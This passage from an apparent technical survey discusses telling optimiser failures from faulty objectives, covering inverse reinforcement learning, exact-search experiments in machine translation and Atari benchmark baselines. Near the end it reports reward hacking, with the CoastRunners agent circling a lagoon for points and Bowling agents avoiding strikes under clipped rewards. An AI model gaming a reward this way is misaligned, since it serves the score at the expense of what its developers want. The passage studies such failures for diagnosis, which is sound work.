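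This ambiguity matters when circumstances change. Suppose a driver takes the left road instead of the right every morning. Rewards of 5 for the left road and 4 for the right explain this, and so do rewards of 5 and −1,000. Then a new road opens that is worth 6 but has a 1% chance of leading onto the right road instead. Under the first pair of rewards, the new road is worth 5.98 on average, so the driver should take it. Under the second, it is worth −4.06, so the driver should stay on the left road. Both pairs rank the left road above the right, so the driver's past choices cannot show which pair is correct.

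### Several demonstrators with known limits

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward function that fits the evidence, and they do not need any demonstrator to be optimal. They assume instead that the team knows a limit ε_k on how far demonstrator k falls below the best possible performance. Let d_k be the share of time, with later time discounted, that the demonstrator spends on each action in each state. The average reward is then r · d_k, and a reward function r remains a candidate only if

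max_d (r · d) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k

for every demonstrator, where the maximum runs over everything that any policy could do. The researchers fix the scale by requiring that the rewards be non-negative and add up to 1.

Adding a demonstrator can only remove candidate reward functions. It is certain to remove some if the new demonstrator spends a share α of its time on state–action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and is known to fall short of the best performance by less than α/n, where n is the number of pairs the earlier demonstrators visited. One function it removes gives a reward of 1/n to each of those n pairs and 0 to all others. The earlier demonstrators all earn the maximum of 1/n under this function, so no limit on their shortfall could exclude it. The new demonstrator earns only (1 − α)/n, which is α/n below the maximum, and its limit rules out a shortfall that large.

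The method can recover the right rewards even if every demonstrator is poor. Every seriously wrong reward function must break some demonstrator's limit, and the demonstrators whose limits rule out these functions must be nearly as bad as their limits allow. Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal route fell short under the inferred rewards, with 0 as the ideal. The shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that fits rewards by how probable they make the observed behaviour, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

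A team may not know the limits, and a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward function. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while watching performance on separate data. The human reference in the verification test does not supply a limit, because the team knows that the person beat the system but not how far the person's behaviour is from the best.

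An ordinary ranking also rules out candidate reward functions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) scores behaviour by a weighted sum of features, so each noiseless preference becomes an inequality that the weights must satisfy. The method then has a person compare the pair of behaviours whose ranking varies most across the remaining weights. If all of these weights already rank a soft landing above a crash, asking a person to compare the two rules out none of them.

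### Goals and mistakes

Without some assumption about a demonstrator's errors, such as a limit on them, behaviour does not narrow down the reward, because it does not show which actions were errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills and biases. An observer who knows the person's behaviour π in every situation still knows only that p(R) = π. Every reward function fits, because for each one there is a planner that produces π.

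Suppose that a pilot usually lands softly but lands hard in a crosswind. The following explanations all fit.

| What the pilot values | How the pilot chooses |
|---|---|
| Soft landings | Skilfully, with mistakes in a crosswind |
| Doing exactly what the pilot does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | In a fixed way, whatever the rewards |
| Avoiding exactly what the pilot does | By always picking the worst option |

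Choosing the simplest explanation would favour the last three over the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The last three explanations need almost nothing more, so they are among the simplest, while the sensible one also needs information to separate mistakes from intentions. Simplicity also doesn't help us tell a goal from its opposite, since a few extra symbols can reverse both the reward function and the planner and leave the behaviour unchanged. The argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, so Armstrong and Mindermann call two of their propositions semi-formal.

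They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about the person's goals or rationality that it cannot get from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree when they call someone irrational. One such assumption is a limit on the demonstrator's errors, which would normally exclude the pilot who always picks the worst option. The verification test relies on another, that the pilot's landing was better than the system's. This judgement ranks the two landings but does not explain why the pilot flew that way.

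### The human as a floor

A system can match a person's performance without learning the person's reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward in state s is w · φ(s), a weighted sum of k known features. For a car, the features might record collisions or the choice of lane. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Nobody has to know the weights, and the expert need not be optimal. The learner needs an environment to practise in and an optimiser that can find a good policy for any weights.

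Let μ(π) be the discounted total of each feature that policy π collects on average. The policy's true quality is then w · μ(π). If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

This holds for every permitted w, so it holds for the true one.

To get this close, the algorithm chooses the weights that give the expert the largest possible lead over all the policies found so far. It trains a new policy on those weights and repeats until no weights give the expert a lead of more than ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that it always stops, and that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) recorded demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With five features, a tolerance of 10% of the largest possible total and 95% confidence, this comes to about 5,300 demonstrations.

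The guarantee is limited by the choice of features. The algorithm may return a mixture that picks one of several policies at random before each trip. Suppose the expert always drives at a moderate speed, while the mixture drives very slowly on half of its trips and very fast on the other half. If speed is the only feature, the expert and the mixture have the same average speed and are equally good under the guarantee. Abbeel and Ng also let a designer inspect the policies and choose one, since at least one of them comes within ε of the expert's true quality.

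Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove a similar result for answering questions, where one mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions. They assume that the true reward function belongs to a known, limited class. Their learner does almost as well as the demonstrator, even an imperfect one, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. Developers usually train language models on examples by choosing the policy that makes the demonstrator's answers most probable, but this method can fail under the same assumption.

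Both guarantees are relative to the demonstrator's average, so poor demonstrations weaken them. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) aim to beat each demonstration individually. They assume that each feature is a cost, so more of it is never better, and that the total cost is a weighted sum of the features. The weights are unknown and non-negative, and may differ between demonstrations. These invented drives illustrate the idea.

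| Drive | Minutes | Hard brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 10 | 4 |
| Driver B | 14 | 1 |
| Cautious system | 11 | 2 |
| Better system | 10 | 1 |

The better system is at least as good as each driver on both features (Pareto dominance), so neither driver's trip is better under any permitted weights. The cautious system beats both drivers if a minute counts as much as a hard brake, but it loses to driver A if only time matters.

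A single policy often cannot dominate every demonstration, so the method minimises a penalty for the features on which it falls short. Poor demonstrations are easy to dominate, so they hardly influence the result. Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 20 people moving a cursor to a target, with features such as squared speed summed over the movement. The learned movements dominated 78% of new human ones, against 50% for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Removing the slowest examples from the training data raised the 50% to at most 72%. The method needs a known or simulated environment and a given set of features. A later extension, *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), treats demonstrations as merely acceptable to the people who gave them and aims for behaviour those people would also accept.

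Dominance also limits what the verification test can show. If the pilot does better than the system on every feature, any positive weights will give the pilot the higher score. The team then learns that the optimiser missed a higher-scoring behaviour, but not whether the weights are sensible. To test the weights, it needs a pair of landings in which each is better on at least one feature, such as a soft landing off the mark and a rougher one on it.

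### Testing a reward on the demonstrations that shaped it

Methods that fit a reward function to demonstrations tend to give those demonstrations high scores. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is designed to do this, since it searches for weights that score the expert higher. Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining candidate reward functions by taking the one under which the demonstrators outscore a policy known or assumed to be much worse by the largest margin. In the extreme case, shown in the second row of the pilot table, the reward is for doing exactly what the pilot does, so no other behaviour can score higher.

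If a team then applies the verification test to the same demonstrations, the human will usually win because the reward was fitted in the human's favour. The comparison can still show that the optimiser fell short, but it is not evidence that the score measures quality. The result is more informative if the human loses despite that bias.

The difficulty applies to the Stanford helicopter, whose developers adjusted the reward weights until the system's flights resembled the pilot's. Demonstrations held out of the fitting would show whether the reward function also fits new flights by the same pilot, but they would not reveal a habit that all the flights share. If every pilot approaches from the left, a fitted reward may favour left-hand approaches, and it will fit the new flights too.

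Kim and colleagues give an example of what such a test would miss. They trained reward models on answers from five simulated demonstrators, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. When they compared fully correct answers with answers that contained at most one error, the model trained with maximum entropy fitting scored the fully correct answer higher only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Their own method reached 70%. To detect this fault, a team needs outputs better than the demonstrations, which it may not have for the tasks that most need a learned reward. It can still ask people to rank new outputs without knowing who produced them.

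### Comparing whole reward functions

Gleave and colleagues compare a learned reward function with a trusted one without training a policy. They point out that a policy can behave well even when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose a user likes A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The system will go to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable it will go to C instead of B.

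Their measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, distance. It is unaffected by multiplying all rewards by a positive number or by potential shaping, neither of which changes which policy is best. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a number. These additions cancel along any path, except for a term that depends only on the starting state. EPIC removes the shaping from both reward functions and calculates the correlation ρ between the remaining rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

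Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising the wrong function is at most

16K‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the trusted rewards and K measures coverage. No transition may be more than K times as common under either function's optimal policy, at any step, as in the chosen collection. A collection in which one action in 1,000 is a throw would need K to be at least 1,000 for a robot that throws every parcel. This is the mechanism behind high regret from low error, and it makes the bound loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and K is 10, the correlation has to exceed about 0.9997 before the bound improves on the worst regret possible.

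A human reference does not provide a trusted reward for every transition, or data that covers what an optimised policy will do. Trusted reward functions rarely exist outside benchmarks. A team could train a substitute on a large set of human judgements, but its errors would add to the distance.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can be computed from a person's ranking, even an incomplete one, without the true reward function. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged as long as everything in the ranking has the same distribution of starting states. Unlike EPIC, it does not come with a bound on regret. Demonstrating one flight does not produce a ranking, so the team must collect alternative flights and judgements of them separately.

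Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculate the coefficient from 500 trajectories, which form 124,750 pairs. They could rank the trajectories because their simulated tasks have a known reward function. The trajectories come from successive stages of training on that true reward, so they may not include the exploits that a faulty reward would encourage.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, practitioners used the coefficient while adjusting reward functions by hand. They reported a 30% lower workload than without it, but still went through about 40 versions. The paper also trains reward models to maximise the coefficient directly. These models must be evaluated on rankings that weren't used to train them, for the same reason that a reward fitted to a pilot's flights must be tested on evidence other than those flights.

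## Exhaustive-search experiments in machine translation

Researchers usually have to judge a scoring function without knowing which output it rates highest. Machine translation is a rare exception, because for some sentences they can compute the highest-scoring translation. They can then check directly whether the system's search missed it and whether that translation is any good.

### How a system scores a translation

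Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes how a neural network writes a translation one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step, the network gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the source sentence and the words written so far. The translation's score is the product of the probabilities of the entries chosen, including the symbol that ends the sentence.

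The simplest search method, greedy search, takes the most probable word at every step. Suppose the network gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "The" a probability of 0.4. If the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "It" and 0.9 after "The", greedy search produces a sentence with a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and misses one with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search, which Ng's speech recogniser also uses, finds the more probable sentence if it keeps two beginnings instead of one. But it can still drop a beginning that would have led to a better score, and Stahlberg notes that it sometimes ends with a lower score than greedy search.

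### Search errors and model errors in statistical translation

Researchers were separating search errors from model errors before neural networks became the standard approach to machine translation. *Fast Decoding and Optimal Decoding for Machine Translation* (Germann, Jahr and colleagues, 2001) compared fast search methods with a slow one that always finds the highest-scoring translation. The system translated French into English and scored an English sentence by multiplying its probability as English by the probability of the French sentence given the English one.

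The longer version of the paper, *Fast and optimal decoding for machine translation* (2004), defines a search error as returning a translation when another has a higher score. The only way to prove such an error is to produce the higher-scoring translation. A human reference is sometimes that translation, but an optimal search always finds one if it exists.

To build one, the researchers turned translation into a travelling-salesman problem. Each French word is a city, and each of its likely English translations is a hotel in that city. The distances between hotels come from the logarithms of the model's probabilities, so the shortest tour of all the cities gives the highest-scoring translation. Standard optimisation software can find that tour, though only for short sentences and a limited vocabulary. These are the results for 101 sentences of eight words, with a human evaluator judging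 which translations were flawless:

| Search method | Seconds per sentence | Search errors | Flawless translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 499 | 0 | 27 |
| Stack (keeps many partial translations) | 5.67 | 20 | 28 |
| Greedy (improves a word-for-word draft) | 2.66 | 43 | 26 |

The number of search errors ranged from 0 to 43, but the number of flawless translations hardly changed. The greedy method missed the highest-scoring translation for 43 sentences. A perfect search would have replaced a flawed translation with a flawless one in four of these cases. In five others, it would have replaced a flawless translation with a flawed one. Germann and colleagues call these five "fortuitous" search errors. In 33 of the remaining cases, both translations were flawed. The researchers concluded that most of the errors came from the model, so better models would bring the largest improvement.

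### Rescoring lists of candidates

Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, asked whether neural translation needed better search or better models. They could not examine every possible translation, so they had two systems each list their 50 best translations and score the other's list. One system was a single network, and the other was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several versions of a network saved during training.

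On German telephone conversations, the single network's choices from its own list had a BLEU score of 34.63. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human translation, on a scale up to 100. When the single network chose from the ensemble's list instead, its score rose to 35.94. The ensemble's list contained a translation that the single network scored above its own choice in only 2.5% of cases, so candidates missed by its search are unlikely to explain the gain. In 90.7% of cases, the single network gave its highest score to a translation on its own list. It did better with the ensemble's list because that list left out bad translations that the single network would have scored highly.

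Niehues and colleagues concluded that existing search methods were sufficient. But their method could reveal a search error only if another beam search had found a higher-scoring translation. If beam searches all tend to drop the same kind of output, comparing their lists cannot reveal these errors.

### The exact search of 2019

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne, University of Cambridge) describes an exhaustive search for a translation model's most probable output. The search can't check every translation individually, because a vocabulary of 32,000 entries allows more translations of 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe. But each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Once the search has found a complete translation with a probability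 of 0.001, it can discard every partial translation that has already fallen below 0.001.

The search uses the score of beam search's translation as its starting threshold, so it can abandon most partial translations early. It extends the rest to completion, raising the threshold whenever it finds a higher-scoring complete translation. When nothing remains to explore, no possible translation scores higher than the best one found.

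Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German news test, using a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The paper gives the rates for the following settings but only plots them for other beam sizes.

| Search | Sentences where it missed the highest score | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 73.58% | 0% | 29.3 |
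| Beam search, 10 candidates | 57.68% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Beam search, 100 candidates | 53.62% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Widening the beam from 10 candidates to 100 made the search take ten times as long but reduced the search error rate by only about four percentage points. Larger beams also lowered BLEU, because the translations became too short. With exact search, BLEU collapsed, and for 51.8% of the sentences the highest-scoring translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sentence symbol.

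An empty translation can score highest because the network multiplies the probabilities of the words in a translation. Suppose that each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.6, and that the network gives the empty translation a probability of 1 in 10,000. The good translation scores 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, which is lower than the empty one. A good ten-word translation scores about 1 in 165, which is much higher. The experiment showed the same effect of length, with the empty translation scoring highest for almost all source sentences longer than 40 words or word parts.

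Beam search avoids the empty translation because it compares partial translations. At the first step, many ordinary words are more probable than the end symbol, so a beam of ten drops the empty translation before the good one is long enough for its total probability to fall below that of the empty one. Stahlberg and Byrne write that a system whose most probable output is empty needs "just the right amount of beam search errors".

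The exploit in the example of the four landings also occurs in machine translation. When a person's translation of a long sentence scores higher than the system's, the verification test correctly attributes the error to the search, but a perfect search would usually return an empty translation.

Stahlberg and Byrne then tried to fix the score. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the highest-scoring ones were still far too short, at 30–50% of the source length. Dividing the logarithm of the score by the length gave translations of about the right length, but exact search still had a lower BLEU score on a subset of the test set than ordinary beam search with ten candidates (36.4 against 37.0). A larger and better network from the same group gave the highest score to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences, so better training reduced the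 problem but did not remove it.

### Looking beyond the single best score

Because an empty translation is easy to notice and forbid, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, extended the exact search to find the ten translations of each sentence that the model scored highest. They compared the model's ranking of the ten with a ranking by COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. On their scale, a perfect ranking scores 100% and a random one averages about 80%. Their standard Chinese–English model scored 81%.

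The model did clearly better than chance at ranking 200 translations sampled from its own probability distribution. Yan and colleagues suspect that it can roughly tell good translations from bad ones but fails at the fine distinctions among those it rates highest, which are the distinctions a perfect optimiser depends on.

They also compared the exact top ten translations with the ten that beam search keeps. On a scale where 0 means average quality and 100 means excellent, the exact top ten scored −75 and beam search's ten scored 19. The order within each list was about equally poor, so beam search helped by leaving out bad translations, not by ordering the rest better.

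On an English–German test, a standard model gave an empty translation the highest score for 64.7% of sentences. Adding machine translations of the training sentences to the training data cut this to 0.93%. The resulting model's top ten translations still scored only 43 on the quality measure, so the low rate of empty translations did not mean that it was almost free of errors.

### The decision to maximise

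The verification test is used to trace a failure to either the search or the score. Both diagnoses depend on the assumption that the system should return the highest-scoring output. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that this decision rule causes many of the failures other researchers had blamed on the model.

A translation model spreads its probability over a huge number of sentences, so even the most probable one may have a very low probability. Eikema and Aziz sampled 1,000 translations per sentence from the model's probability distribution. On news translated between English and German, the distinct translations in a sample together covered only 7–9% of the total probability on average. The beam search output appeared in the sample for fewer than half of the sentences. Empty translations were also rare, and samples that contained any had about one among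 the 1,000.

The random samples were fairly similar to human translations in length, word choice and word order. The beam-search outputs were less similar and usually too short. The model had therefore learned a good deal about translation that its highest-scoring output did not reflect.

Eikema and Aziz recommend choosing translations by minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system samples several translations and returns the one most similar, on average, to all of them. If it samples "It is cold today", "It's cold today", "Today it is cold" and an empty translation, it will return one of the first three, because the empty one is unlike the others. With 30 samples per sentence, this rule beat beam search when the model had little training data (26.0 against 24.3 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation). It scored lower than beam search on English and German (34.4 against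 37.1). The experiment shows that a different rule can work, but not that beam search is a poor choice in general.

A mathematical argument is stronger because it applies even to a perfect model. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a sentence with 20 equally good translations. In a fraction ε of the training data, one of 10 bad outputs replaces the good translation. Each good translation then has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so a bad output has the highest probability only if ε is above one third. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each with so little probability that a bad output has the highest probability as soon as ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰.

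If one training example in a trillion is bad in this way, a model that has learned the data perfectly will give a bad output the highest score, even though sampling from the same model would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion tries. Choosing the most probable output can also remove other kinds of noise. If people misspell one word in ten, a random 100-word story contains about ten misspellings, but the most probable story contains none.

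In the case of the abstracts, the verification test would find a scoring error, since a bad output scores higher than a good one. This is correct in that probability is the wrong quantity to maximise. But Ng's advice for the speech recogniser, to improve how the system learns its probabilities, would not help, because they are already right. The team needs to change how it uses the probabilities, by sampling, choosing the most representative output, or excluding the bad outputs before maximising.

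Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that real models are imperfect, and the lower rate of empty translations in the larger Cambridge network suggests that flaws in the model are part of the cause. Eikema and Aziz similarly claim only that maximising is "at least partially responsible".

### Why human text scores lower

The same reasoning explains why a human reference often scores lower than the output of a search when the score is a probability. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about a trillion times as probable as any particular sequence with 80 heads and 20 tails, but there are so many sequences of the second kind that real tosses usually contain about 80 heads and practically never 100. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this point to text. Always choosing the most probable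 word produces text that carries almost no information, while ordinary text contains a normal share of less probable words.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), by Ari Holtzman and colleagues. In Eikema and Aziz's summary, beam search chooses words with disproportionately high probabilities compared with those in natural language. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a similar gap for more recent machine text. On 200 samples, the average perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was 40.0 for human text and 30.2 for machine text. The scores came from GPT-2, an older model, and varied so much within each group that those of many human and machine texts overlapped.

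A model that has learned the probabilities of human text exactly can therefore assign a person's translation a lower probability than the machine's, even when the person's is better. This shows that probability is a poor measure of quality among the most probable translations, not that the model learned badly.

### Whether the results hold for current language models

Most of these experiments concern translation networks built before 2022. Developers now often translate with general language models trained further to follow instructions. Yoshida and colleagues ran the exact search on early general language models, each with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. With LLaMA, which had no such further training, the highest-scoring response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to respond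 to users. When LLaMA's highest-scoring response was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. This fits the argument that each good output scores lower when many of them share the probability.

Forbidding the empty response did not solve the problem for LLaMA. Yoshida's thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the highest-scoring output for 17.2% of prompts then became a typesetting command that closes a block of code. One exploit had replaced another, as happens when a team patches a reward function without testing for new exploits.

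Recent studies use beam search and sampling instead of exact search, so they do not show whether an empty response still has the highest score in the newest models. They do show how well probability tracks quality. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) examines Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Among models trained only to continue text, the correlation between an answer's probability and its correctness varied and was often negative, consistently so on a test of following instructions. After further training, it was consistently positive. But among answers from a single search method, the correlations still varied between models and tasks.

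A modest search still helps in machine translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that beams of 4 to 10 candidates are still the most common in working systems. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that when language models translate, a beam of five is slower than sampling but gives consistently better translations. The best width varies by target language. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), a multilingual model translated from English into 124 languages, and a beam of seven improved the results for roughly half of them.

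Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, found that a strong translation model's probabilities were still an imperfect guide to translation quality. Beam search with five candidates did worse than drawing ten translations at random from the model and choosing the best with a learned quality measure. The researchers then trained the model to raise the correlation between a translation's probability and its measured quality, using 16 translations of each of about 2,000 source sentences per language.

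After this training, the same beam search did about as well as picking the best of 100 random translations. The improvement also appeared in human ratings, not only on the learned measure. Bilingual speakers rated 200 English–Chinese translations from each version of the model on a scale of 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.77 to 5.49. The retrained model's translation was better in 106 cases and worse in 32.

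## Training experiments in games and robot control

Researchers in reinforcement learning can rarely search every possible behaviour for the highest score, the way Stahlberg and Byrne searched translations. A good human performance is therefore often the best evidence that a higher score is possible. Two video games show the two results of the verification test. In Montezuma's Revenge, people scored thousands of points while learning systems scored almost none. In CoastRunners, a learning system outscored people by driving a boat in circles.

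### A score that agents could not raise

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a system called DQN (deep Q-network) on 49 Atari 2600 games, giving it little more than the screen images and the score. On 29 of them it earned more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. It did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a labyrinth in search of keys and treasure, and scored about as well there as it would have by pressing buttons at random.

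Random play earns 0 points in Montezuma's Revenge, and the usual human baseline is 4,753. The human tester played on the same emulator as DQN, with the sound off and without pausing or saving, so DQN could in principle have produced the same play. People know beforehand that keys open doors and that skulls are dangerous, which gives them a head start, but a machine could still reach their scores. The test therefore suggests that the optimiser is at fault and falls short by at least several thousand points.

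OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) explains where the optimiser failed. These systems begin by acting at random and then repeat whatever earned a reward. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. If random play managed each step one time in ten, it would reach the key once in 100,000 attempts. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the system learns nothing until one succeeds.

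Salimans and Chen (2018), at OpenAI, used one recorded human game to get around the problem. Their agent first played from a point near the end of the recording. Once it matched or beat the human's score on the rest of the game in at least 20% of attempts, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, and they repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning. It reached 74,500 points, more than any previously published result. The agent was trained to maximise the game's score and did not have to copy the human's moves. Because the researchers changed where the agent started but not how the game was scored, their success supports the conclusion that the problem lay in the optimiser.

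However, some training runs failed, the others needed careful tuning, and the method did not work on the Atari games Gravitar and Pitfall. When the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. They report that such disturbances also lower human scores, but by less.

Other researchers trained agents to play Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations. The best average score was 11,347 when Stanley and Clune published *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* in November 2018. Go-Explore beat that score by searching the game for good runs and then training an agent on them. Many later systems added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most such methods still fail to score at all.

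Two systems from 2026 do much better. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, also replace the human demonstration with one that a search produces. Many copies of the game run in parallel, with players acting at random. When a player dies, its copy restarts from the surviving player with the most points or, in a tie, from the tied player in the least familiar situation. The agent then learns from the best recorded games by starting near their ends, as Salimans and Chen's agent did. This gave the best results so far on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture among methods that use no game-specific knowledge.

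The search depends on saving and restoring the game, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical on a physical machine. The other system, Wayfarer, learns from a single stream of play. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes how it discovers longer skills, such as crossing a room, and chooses among them as if each were one action. It is the best agent of its kind on ten especially hard Atari games, with some of its largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge. Like the demonstrations, these advances changed how agents explore and learn, but not what the game rewards.

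### The human behind "superhuman"

Whether an agent still falls short of people depends on which people it is compared with. For the 2015 baseline, the tester practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of at most five minutes. The average became the 100% mark on a scale where random play is 0%:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play one of four games they had never played before. In three of the games, participants reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. The comparison slightly favours the participants, because it uses each person's best score so far and the tester's average. Still, the tester, with only two hours of practice, was evidently far from the best that people can do.

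Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) therefore proposed world records as the reference in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* They found records for 58 games. On the usual scale, the median score is about 4,400% for the records and about 200% for Rainbow, a leading agent at the time. The percentages below show how much the reference matters for their own improved agent, Rainbow-IQN. They are calculated by applying the formula to its reported scores, first with the tester as the human and then with the record holder.

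| Game | Random | Tester | Record | Rainbow-IQN | Against tester | Against record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,669 | 621,535 | 7,385 | 473% | 1.2% |
| Asterix | 269 | 8,503 | 1,000,000 | 28,015 | 337% | 2.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 243 | 6,952 | 290,090 | 6,091 | 87% | 2.0% |

In Space Invaders, the tester cannot serve as a human reference because the agent plays better. A team that compared the two would conclude that the agent was superhuman and might stop looking for faults. If the team instead compared the agent with the record holder, who scored over 600,000 points more, it would find a large optimiser shortfall. Similarly, the agent that learned Montezuma's Revenge from one demonstration scored about 16 times the usual baseline but only 6% of the record of 1,219,200.

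Across all 58 games, Rainbow-IQN's median score was 3.1% of the way from random play to the world record, and the agent beat the record in four games. According to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), researchers nevertheless claimed superhuman performance once an agent had beaten the usual baseline on all 57 games of a standard set. The review argues for using world records as the baseline.

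Records also have problems as references. Players set them over several hours, while researchers often stopped an agent's game after 5 or 30 minutes. An agent cannot reach such a score in that time, so Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit. A record is also a player's best game, while an agent's result is an average. The record shows that the score is possible, but comparing the agent's average with it exaggerates how far the agent is from typical expert play.

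Scores in the game Asterix can be misleading because the emulator subtracts a million points when a player reaches a million. Toromanoff and colleagues found that an agent playing almost perfectly therefore got final scores anywhere between zero and a million, sometimes lower than those of weaker agents.

The test also has to use the number that the optimiser maximises. DQN and many later agents trained on clipped rewards, which turn every gain into 1 and every loss into −1. In Bowling, a perfect series of strikes earns 300 points at once, but only 1 after clipping. Agents therefore learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one, which earns more small rewards. Such an agent beats an expert on clipped rewards, which correctly shows that the reward is at fault. Using the game's own score would wrongly put the fault on the optimiser, because the expert scores higher.

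### A boat that outscored people by going in circles

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that OpenAI included in an internal benchmark. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a trained agent that found a lagoon where its boat could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets. It timed each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the course, the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

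Here the verification test instead reveals a scoring error, because the agent scores higher even though people clearly race better. A better optimiser would at most have found a higher-scoring circle. The test could reveal the error only because the optimiser was good enough to find the lagoon. Early in training, a human player would presumably have outscored the agent, and the same test would have pointed to the optimiser as the problem.

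DeepMind (2020) treats the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the agent towards the real goal, and notes that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based. Potential-based rewards cancel out over a loop, apart from the effect of discounting, so a boat that returned to its starting point would have gained nothing from them, but in CoastRunners every lap of the lagoon earned more points.

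Here too, a human reference has to come from someone pursuing the goal the developers care about. The 20% figure compares the agent with players who were presumably racing. Someone who cared only about points might have found the lagoon and matched the agent's score, but that run would not be better than the racers'.

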